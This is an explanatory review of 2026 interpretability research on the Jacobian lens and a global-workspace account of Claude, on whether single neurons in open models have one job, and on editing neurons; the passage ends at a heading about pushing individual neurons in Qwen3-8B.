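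The argument borrows from global workspace theory. In this theory of the human brain, many specialised processes run unconsciously and in parallel, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when it enters a small shared workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the same functions in Claude, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They take no position on whether the model feels anything.

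### Splitting a stream vector into words and a remainder

To find out which words a stream vector h contains, the researchers approximate it with a few J-lens vectors, each of which belongs to one token:

h = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k + r

A greedy algorithm called gradient pursuit picks the vectors that together explain as much of h as possible. The number of vectors, k, is usually at most 25, and none of their coefficients c may be negative. The weighted sum of these vectors is the J-space component of h, and r is the remainder.

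The J-space is the set of all vectors that such a sum can produce exactly. Despite its name, it isn't a linear subspace. A vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, and the J-lens vectors typically span the whole stream, so without the limit on k and the rule about signs, every vector would be in the J-space.

In a toy example, the stream has two dimensions, the vocabulary has three tokens with vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the limit k is 1. The J-space then consists of three rays from the origin. The point on these rays nearest to h = (3, 1) is (3, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 1). Both (3, 0) and (0, 1) lie in the J-space, but their sum does not, so the J-space is not a subspace, which would contain the sums of its members. With a larger k, the rays become cones, and the J-space is the union of a huge number of them.

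This means that no single fixed projection removes the J-space, so an editor has to find the active words again for every stream vector. The split also isn't unique, because the J-lens vectors overlap and the algorithm can pick a similar but wrong word, such as "26" or "29" when the model is still computing 21.

### How much it holds, and in which layers

Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 by depth. The J-lens gives noisy results until about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, it returns abstract words that tend to persist from one token to the next. In the last few layers, it switches to the word the model is about to output.

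One way to estimate how many words are active at once is to add J-lens vectors to a sum until the next one improves the fit no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this happened at around 25 vectors. After subtracting the variance explained by the same number of random directions, these vectors together never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance in the stream. By this measure, at least 90 per cent of the variance lies outside the J-space.

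Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, thought 25 was high. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they and their colleagues compare it with the three or four items that human working memory typically holds, and suggest that several words may stand for one idea. An experiment with lists of 80 words supports this suggestion. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared in the J-lens's top 25 at any one point across all the middle layers, and only one or two in a single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared once the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. The model was evidently representing the category through its members. When the list moved on to colours, the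 animals soon disappeared.

Dehaene and colleagues also asked for evidence of ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace that brain recordings show. The Anthropic team replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the residual stream changed smoothly with the proportions. From about layer 38, it stayed close to its value for one country or the other and switched between them at a threshold. This measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so it is also some evidence that the boundary at layer 38 is a property of the model and not just the depth at which the lens starts to work.

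### Reporting a concept and holding one on request

The first experiments tested whether the J-space determines what the model reports thinking of. The researchers prompted Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens. When they replaced the "Soccer" vector with the "Rugby" vector, the model answered "Rugby". In another experiment, they told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the vector for a word like "lightning" while it processed the question. In most trials the model named the word when it reported the thought, and it didn't output the word earlier.

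The researchers chose J-lens vectors for their effect on what a model says, so that effect is unsurprising. To test whether the rest of the stream could do the same, they built a vector for each concept without using the J-lens, by recording the stream after "Tell me about" the concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space component, which held a median of 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a remainder, which held the other 93 or so. Swapping concepts along the J-space component brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder.

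The researchers rescaled both parts to the same size for this test. In the original concept vector, the J-space component is only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so the test compares their effects per unit of length, not how much each contributes in an ordinary run. In a further control, the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values throughout, and the remainder's small effect fell to zero. The remainder had therefore affected the answer only through the J-space in later layers.

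In a second set of experiments, the model had to hold something in mind during another task. Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits or work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "orange" in the citrus task. In the arithmetic task, it showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Neither the fruit nor the arithmetic appeared in the copied sentence.

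This is weaker evidence of control than it looks, because mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space almost as often as instructing the model to concentrate on it did. Telling the model not to think about the concept hardly lowered that rate, though telling it that the concept was irrelevant did.

In a better test, researchers told the model to imagine something false, for example that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. The instruction raised "python" in the J-lens by several standard deviations. A probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, stayed within about one standard deviation of its baseline, while real examples of the imagined property moved such probes by three to six. The model had put the label in its J-space without changing how it represented the code.

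### Intermediate steps

Claude completes the spider prompt from the first section, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", with "8", and swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer to "6". On 50 such two-step prompts, swapping a concept for a random one from the same category gave the expected new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

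Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept ("spider") took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer ("8") directly. This is evidence against the objection that the first swap works only because the "spider" vector overlaps with the vector for "8". If that were so, both swaps should work at the same depth.

They also repeated the splitting experiment on 90 two-step prompts. They built the probes for the intermediate concept from other prompts that imply it. The J-space component accounted for roughly 10 to 15 per cent of each probe's variance. The table shows the results beside those for naming an item.

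| What the researchers swapped | New item among top five answers | Two-step answer changed as expected |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainder does more in reasoning than in naming, but most of its effect again passes through the J-space.

For the arithmetic prompt (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. Swapping 42 for 63 made Sonnet 4.5 favour 70, which is 63 + 7. Swapping 21 for 63 made it favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The answer depended on which step 63 replaced, so later parts of the model were calculating with it, not just passing it to the output. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space, with only its result appearing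 there.

### One concept, many readers

If the J-space is a workspace, many parts of the model should be able to use the same entry. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes replacing "France" with "China" in the same way on four prompts. Claude then gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese, the continent as Asia and the currency as the yuan.

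The swap worked less consistently across other kinds of concept. The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each. The swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and none of 48 for numbers. It failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space before the swap. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them along directions that the J-lens vectors for number words don't match.

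The weights also suggest that the model uses J-lens vectors broadly. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next MLP layer and measured the size of its output. In the middle layers, J-lens vectors produced up to about ten times as much output as random directions, while the writing vectors of individual neurons produced about as much as random directions. This test is an approximation, because an MLP layer normally reads a direction together with everything else in the stream, but it suggests that the model uses a typical neuron's output far less widely than a J-lens vector.

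Certain attention heads specialise in copying J-space content to later tokens. The researchers ranked heads in the middle layers by how much they do this and set the outputs of the top 1 per cent to zero. The model then reported an implanted thought 9 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. In ordinary text, its most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent when they removed random heads instead.

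### What still works without the J-space

The best evidence that some processing bypasses the J-space comes from tasks that all need the same fact. Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space at the question's tokens. The model then identified the passage's language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish text. The pattern held across eight passages. "Spanish" was present in the J-lens in every task, including those where swapping it had no effect.

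A test of line lengths on eleven passages gave a similar result. A model that continues text with fixed-width lines must track how many characters it has written. No numbers appeared in the J-lens while it did this, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the swap changed one answer from 46 to 65. The model could evidently bring the count into the J-space when a question required it.

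They then suppressed the whole J-space by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, over a band of layers, except those for words the intact model was about to output. They tested the model on fourteen tasks. It did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a text. Performance on two-step reasoning fell to nearly zero under the strongest version of the suppression. Summaries, translations and sonnets were much worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from its own text.

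Anthropic describes this as the loss of Claude's "higher-order cognitive functions", which is too strong for tasks whose scores fell but did not collapse. Gurnee and colleagues also admit they can't say in advance which computations will use the J-space. Performance held up on multiple-choice questions about facts but not on TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering options. They suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, but then the claim that automatic tasks bypass it would be true by definition. The Spanish and line-length experiments avoid this problem, because their tasks use the same information and differ only in what the model must do with it.

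### What this means for an edit

If the account is right, an edit to a J-space concept is efficient but hard to confine. Changing "France" to "China" once changes the answers to several different questions, so someone who wanted to change only the capital would have to intervene later, after the model has started to look it up. Removing a concept from the J-space also doesn't remove the information from the model. Claude still writes Spanish without "Spanish" in its J-space, so changing the output language requires an edit outside the J-space.

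The effect of ablating a vector also depends on the layer. At the suggestion of Dehaene and colleagues, the Anthropic team adapted a psychology test that pits deliberate control against an automatic response. The model read a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, which implies France without naming it. In one task it had to name the country, and in the other it had to name a different one. Ablating the "France" vector in layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Ablating it in layers 38 to 54 barely affected the first task, but in the second the model failed to avoid "France" about five times as often. Deleting a concept in early layers to stop a model from mentioning it could therefore make the model mention it more.

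Swaps easily overshoot on smaller models, according to a warning on Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, an online tool with ready-made lenses for 36 open models. Limiting the swap to fewer layers gave the desired result.

### Disputes about the lens and the workspace

The J-lens vectors span the whole residual stream, so the J-space can't be a separate channel with its own dimensions. Perhaps the experiments only distinguish concepts the model stores along single-word directions from concepts it stores in other ways, rather than deliberate from automatic processing. The splitting experiments partly answer this objection, because the remainder contains information about the same concept in another form but rarely changed an answer when the J-space coordinates were held fixed. These experiments don't show that every concept the model reasons with has a form the J-lens can detect.

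Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, accepts most of the case in a review for the same collection of commentaries. Nanda argues that a model that reasons in several steps within one pass has to store intermediate results in the stream, and that if many later parts use a result, it is efficient to give it one consistent direction. But those directions need not match the vocabulary, so the J-lens vectors only approximate them. This matters more for editing than for reading, because ablating an approximate direction removes only part of a concept, and pushing harder to compensate also amplifies the error. Nanda adds that the lens shows which variables a model stores but reveals little about how the model computes them, so it doesn't replace circuit analysis.

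Nanda's team reproduced several of the findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. On some prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, so the evidence for separate steps is less clear in Qwen than in Claude.

A replication on GPT-2, a family of small models from 2019, was less successful. An independent tester compared how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The J-lens ranked it lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the 124-million-parameter version and at all but one of 23 in the 355-million version. Fitting the J-lens on more text didn't change this. Gurnee and colleagues had found the same weakness when using the lens on Claude. They regard it as intended, because a lens that predicts the output well tends to miss the intermediate steps. On six sets of prompts with a known unspoken step, the J-lens identified that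 step more reliably than the logit lens did.

That reply covers only part of the GPT-2 result. The tester also checked words up to five tokens further ahead, where the J-lens should do well, and it did worse there too. The J-lens may be a poor tool for models of this size. However, the tester didn't look for unspoken steps, and the swaps on Dallas questions worked in a Gemma model with only 4 billion parameters.

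The restriction to single tokens is a more serious practical limit. In the J-lens, "blackmail" appears only as the fragment "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that a reader has to connect. The lens also lists concepts such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they relate. Gurnee and colleagues tried an alternative for longer words, the template lens. They had Claude write passages that lead up to a given word, averaged the residual stream across the ends of those passages, and corrected for what the passages for all words have in common. Swapping the resulting vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the nationality given for a composer from Russian to German, which the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the names could not do. But the template lens sometimes skips to the answer too early, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in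 advance.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a different improvement, the J++ lens. The original J-lens averages derivatives over all positions equally, though some positions contribute mostly noise. The J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, averages the derivatives within each cluster and combines these averages using learned weights, which in practice mainly discard the bad clusters. It also changes how the derivatives are calculated and filters out spurious words. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can directly replace the J-lens. In their tests it found intermediate steps more reliably, but the note is preliminary, and the new lens still reads out only single tokens.

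Dehaene and colleagues point to two differences from the brain that affect how the workspace functions. First, the brain sustains its workspace with feedback loops, while a transformer passes information through its layers once per token. They think the sequence of layers, and the model's rereading of its own output, may partly make up for the lack of loops. Second, their theory predicts workspace neurons with a distinctive shape and long-range connections, but the J-space has no neurons of its own, and its directions run across the same units that carry everything else.

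## Whether a neuron has one job

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raises the probability of the word "John". *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows this effect on two prompts with little else in common, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel.

The neuron adds the same concept to the residual stream on both prompts, although the texts that activate it make it seem to have two jobs. Later parts of the model use that concept to complete different facts. Setting the neuron's output to zero would weaken "John" on both prompts, and on any others where the neuron promotes the name.

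The direction −w, the reverse of the neuron's writing vector w, promotes "John". A gated neuron's activation is a = SiLU(g·x)(u·x). This neuron's gate is open only when u·x is negative, so its large activations are all negative. The activation can also be positive when g·x and u·x are both negative, but it stays small because SiLU never falls below about −0.28. Since w and −w can promote quite different words, some researchers study the two signs separately and call them the neuron's poles.

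In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published a description of every neuron in this model. For each neuron, they had a language model propose candidate descriptions and kept the one that best helped another model predict the neuron's activations. This procedure favors descriptions that fit the texts that activate a neuron, and the description of neuron 2760 doesn't mention John.

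Someone who wants to edit a neuron therefore has to find out what makes it fire (take on a large activation), what it writes to the stream, and which later parts of the model read that output. The case against studying neurons was based mostly on what makes them fire.

### Superposition and the case against neurons

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it fires on several things that seem unrelated, and monosemantic if it fires on only one. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction nearly perpendicular to the others.

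A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles, but for many more at nearly right angles. Two random vectors of length one typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, which is 0.016 in the 4,096-dimensional stream of Llama 3.1 8B. The chance that their dot product is larger than ε, in either direction, is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). N vectors form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so one can find N directions with every overlap below ε as long as

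N < e^(dε²/4)

With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, that guarantees about 28,000 directions. With ε = 0.15, it guarantees ten billion.

The overlaps make reading less accurate. Suppose a model adds k features to a stream with d dimensions, each with strength 1 and a random direction. A later part that reads one of them gets 1 plus noise of about √(k/d). If d is about 4,000, the noise with 100 active features is about 0.16 and the reading is still clear. With 4,000 active features, the noise is about as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works only if few of the stored features are active at once.

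The same idea applies to the space of neuron activations, where it produces polysemantic neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example in which two neurons represent five concepts as the corners of a pentagon. If the pentagon is centred at zero and "dog" lies along the first neuron's axis, with "apple" and "heart" as the next two corners, the five concepts give that neuron activations of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so it responds to all of them. When "dog" and "heart" are active together, their sum measures 0.62 along the "apple" direction but only 0.19 along "dog" or "heart", so the model would wrongly detect "apple".

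In 2022, Anthropic's interpretability team trained tiny networks to see whether they would store more features than they had neurons, which is called superposition. One network had to remember 400 features with 30 neurons. The networks did store more features than they had neurons, provided each feature was rarely active. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still lists superposition as a cause of polysemantic neurons.

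Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, however. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways they can arise. In the simplest, two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, so both neurons respond to both features even though each feature could have had its own neuron. Polysemantic neurons can also arise when the network represents features nonlinearly, or when it builds representations by composition without separate features.

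Evidence from language models also suggested that most neurons don't have one clear job. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. In the small one-layer model it studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An automated project at OpenAI in the same year found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet republished in 2026, compared random samples of 50 neurons and 50 features from a sparse autoencoder. The neurons were much harder to interpret and typically fired in several unrelated contexts. Results like these led many researchers to work with learned features instead, as in the attribution graphs for the Dallas question.

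### Small circuits made of neurons

If every concept involves many neurons, a circuit of neurons should be much larger than a circuit of learned features. Arora and colleagues checked this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has".

They scored each unit's importance on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. They then kept the highest-scoring units, set all the others to their average values, and ran the model on 40 new pairs. Writing m for the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one, the score was

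faithfulness = (m with the circuit only − m with no circuit) / (m of the intact model − m with no circuit)

"No circuit" means that every unit is set to its average. If the intact model favours the right verb by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.6, and the model with no circuit by 0, faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers then calculated the same ratio with the circuit ablated and everything else intact. This ratio should be near 0 if the circuit includes all the parts that matter.

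The model has about 459,000 neurons. On the order of 100 were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse because they measured something else. An MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons:

output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_n w_n

The units of a circuit can be the activations a₁ to a_n or the entries of the output vector. Earlier work used the output entries as its "neurons". But each neuron's writing vector has thousands of entries, so even a single important neuron affects thousands of output entries. When Arora and colleagues used activations instead, circuits shrank by a factor of about 100.

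They suspect that activations do better because they form a privileged basis, which means that the architecture gives the individual axes a special role. The function inside a neuron works on one activation at a time, so rotating the space changes the result. For example, a function that sets negative numbers to zero turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. No such function acts on the residual stream, so its coordinates should have no special role.

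The theory that the residual stream has no preferred axes is only roughly true. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) found that similar response patterns recur along single coordinates of the residual stream in independently trained models. This may be because a few neurons supply most of the input to a given coordinate, which then takes on their pattern. Some coordinates would then be easier to interpret than the theory predicts, but they would not be better units of analysis than the neurons themselves.

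The choice of activations closed only part of the gap with learned features. With integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than features did. The scoring method that the same researchers used for the Dallas question removed the remaining difference, and it needed only one backward pass instead of ten.

A neuron in a small circuit may still have other jobs. A neuron that helps with verbs could also belong to a circuit for French recipes, and this test wouldn't reveal it. The result does weaken the argument that a researcher must learn a new set of features before tracing anything. But 200 neurons are still a lot to read one by one, which Arora and colleagues list as a limitation.

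### Cammarata's case that networks are already clean

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the standard evidence for superposition, including some that Cammarata had helped produce.

That evidence came from InceptionV1, an image recognition network. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. The best-known polysemantic neuron in the same network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata now proposes that it detects a V shape common to both.

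Cammarata also retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer had been easy to interpret before, but 99 to 100 per cent were afterwards. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. If networks used superposition to save space, the smaller ones should have combined more unrelated things. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This is good evidence about this network, where the architecture seems to have caused much of the difficulty in interpreting neurons, but a language model has to represent far more.

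For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. About 90 per cent of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. These figures are for poles rather than whole neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in only about 81 per cent of neurons.

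Cammarata explains most of the remaining variety by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains new triggers, each related to an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last triggers would think they were unrelated.

The estimate also depends on the threshold below which activations are ignored. A neuron for the *Titanic* fires weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines. Some of its triggers that seemed unrelated came just before the word "boat". The tool that flagged them analyzed only the preceding text, so it did not detect this pattern.

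### Testing the neurons of a larger model

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

The researchers first tested how many activations the model needs. When they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the remaining 92.2 per cent to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a model with a loss of 2, this rise lowers the typical probability of the correct token (its geometric mean) from 13.5 to 12.8 per cent. The weak activations therefore contribute little to ordinary predictions,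 although the average could hide larger damage on rare kinds of text.

They next asked what each neuron's strong activations do. For each activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected, then grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". A neuron with two modes might take part in two quite different computations. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One exception is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

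Finally, the researchers had AI agents run experiments on neurons and describe them in words. A judge given only the description could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. This test was fairly easy, because the alternative was random text, which rarely mentions the neuron's subject. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the neuron with these simulated values repaired 73 per cent of the ablation damage that such a replacement could possibly repair.

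The agents could also write passages on which the neurons fired more strongly than anywhere in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is stronger evidence, because a description that merely fit some known examples would be unlikely to help them write such passages. All these tests favour strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

### What a neuron writes

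In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap decode what a neuron adds to the stream. They call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because only the amount it writes depends on the context.

A neuron therefore can't write "John" on one prompt and "Peter" on another, unless its activation changes sign. But if w were the sum of the directions for "John" and "purple", each activation would promote both words, and other neurons would have to cancel whichever was wrong. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to decode the writing vectors and switched neurons off to check the results. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

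This result is compatible with much of the older evidence. A rater who looks at the texts that activate neuron 2760 finds passwords and the Gospels and reasonably concludes that it is polysemantic, even though looking at what it writes turns up only "John". Similarly, the automatic description of the "say a capital" neuron in the Dallas circuit is about the word "is" in sentences on state capitals. That explains when the neuron fires, but its effect is to make the model name a capital.

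The J-lens may make neurons look simpler than they are, because it can find only concepts that a single token can name. If a neuron wrote "John" together with a concept that has no single-token name, such as a grammatical role, the J-lens might show only "John".

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This answers an older objection that researchers couldn't compare neurons from different layers because each layer represents concepts in its own way. We would also expect this result if each layer adds to a sum that later layers read directly. Someone editing the model can therefore expect the vector for "John" from layer 28 to promote "John" at many other layers too.

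But vectors with the same meaning don't always have the same effect. In the Dallas experiments on Gemma, replacing "Texas" at the city token stopped working once attention heads had copied the information to the end of the prompt. After that, a vector at the city token can still represent "Texas" without affecting the output.

### Larger models need more neurons per token

All the sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues come from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the group inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models, and the other 17 were dense, meaning every neuron runs on every token. The group measured how many neurons each model had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent.

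Within each dense family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed 20 times as many per token.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
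| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may come from setting the limit as a percentage of each model's own loss. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so the limit may allow them a smaller absolute change in loss. This seems unlikely to account for a twentyfold rise.

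These numbers are far larger than the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed for verbs, but the tests are very different. The verb test measures only the choice between two forms, while the loss depends on everything that makes one next token more likely than another. The verb test also sets the other neurons to their averages, which preserves any contribution that is the same on every sentence, whereas the loss test sets them to zero.

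The study doesn't contradict the estimate that 90 per cent of poles have one main job, because it counts neurons without examining what they do. A larger model could have more specialised neurons, each of them easy to describe. But the study shows that having neurons with one clear job wouldn't make a large model easy to understand, because a person who understood every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model would still have to follow a few hundred thousand of them for each token. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90 per cent figure.

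### The effect of expert routing

Tigges and colleagues left untouched the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which runs on every token alongside the experts that the router selects. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert's neurons, the share of active neurons kept under the original rule rose from about 8 to about 18 per cent. With all the neurons ranked together, the model needed 12 per cent to stay within the same limit. Activity is still sparse by this count, but less so than the original figure suggests.

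The router may also make individual neurons look more selective than they are. Suppose a neuron would respond to both guitars and rivers, but its expert receives only tokens from texts about music. The neuron will seem to respond only to guitars, because it never runs on texts about rivers. inneratom-ai tested this in two mixture-of-experts models by grouping the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The group hasn't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the effect could be smaller because the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

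This objection matters if the question is whether training produces neurons with a single meaning, because much of the neuron's selectivity comes from the router. It matters less to someone editing the neuron, who cares only about the tokens on which it runs. Changing the guitar neuron can't directly affect texts about rivers if its expert never receives them.

### What counts as one job

Cammarata's essay received a mixed response, according to MIT Technology Review reporting summarised in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of a top model's inner workings that anyone understands at under 0.01 per cent. Neel Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture.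 Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because they are about different things. To explain why the model gave a particular answer, a researcher would have to know how the neurons work together, as well as what most of them respond to.

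*Darkness Visible* (2026) provides a more direct counterexample from an older model, GPT-2 Small. It examines one MLP layer and names 27 neurons with clear individual roles, mostly controlling which of the layer's other computations take effect. It classifies the remaining 3,040 or so as entangled and suggests that a sparse autoencoder would be more useful for them. GPT-2 has no gated neurons, and Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may have let newer models represent more features while keeping activity sparse. This could reconcile the results.

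Counting a neuron's jobs requires deciding which triggers belong together. Barez and colleagues define concepts as distinct, reusable units of information that one can recognise in different contexts, and include those that are meaningful only within the model. By that definition, the neuron that responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" might represent one concept or three. The risk for Cammarata's position is that a resourceful researcher can find some connection within almost any list of texts. A description is more convincing when it correctly predicts new cases, so the simulations and the newly written passages matter more than the percentage of neurons with one job.

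Even good predictions depend on which texts the researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, argues that testing on ordinary documents isn't enough because interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behaviour. It asks for results on gibberish, strange tokens known to cause erratic output, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A neuron that seems to have one job on ordinary text might have another on these inputs, just as the Colorado neuron has its rare tornado mode.

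### Which parts read the output

A neuron that writes only "John" can have several effects, depending on how later parts of the model use the name. Attention heads can copy it to later tokens, other neurons can combine it with a surname, and the unembedding can turn it into the next word. Tigges and colleagues group activations into modes based partly on which later neurons use them, so the modes include some information about these effects.

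The effect of editing a neuron may also depend on how much its activation changes. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated one. If neurons' writing vectors behave like this, doubling an activation could produce a different effect instead of a stronger version of the same one. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the experiment shows that such behavior is possible in ordinary language models, but not how common it is.

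Suppose someone wanted Llama to stop promoting "John" for the password tool but to keep doing so for the Gospel. Setting the neuron's writing vector to zero would weaken both, but changing its gate vector g could stop the first without affecting the second. Let p be a unit vector for password software, and suppose the stream contains 3 units of p on the password prompt and none on the Gospel prompt. If g contains 2 units of p, then p adds 6 to g·x on the password prompt. If g·x is 4 there, removing p from g would lower it to −2. With u·x at −2, the activation would change from −7.9 to about 0.5, and the neuron would no longer promote "John" on that prompt. The activation on the Gospel prompt would not change.

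This requires knowing p and being sure that the model doesn't need the same part of the gate for any other text. Other neurons may also promote "John" for the password tool, since models often use several neurons to recall one fact.

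## Pushing one neuron at a time in Qwen3-8B

Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers with 12,288 MLP neurons in each. The Neuron Persona Library's website *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* (October 2026) lists the model's answers to "Who are you?" when each of these 442,368 neurons is pushed on its own. The model normally answers that it is Qwen, a large language model developed by Alibaba Cloud, but it answers "I am a smallpox virus" when neuron 271 in layer 7 is pushed upward.

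### How a push spreads

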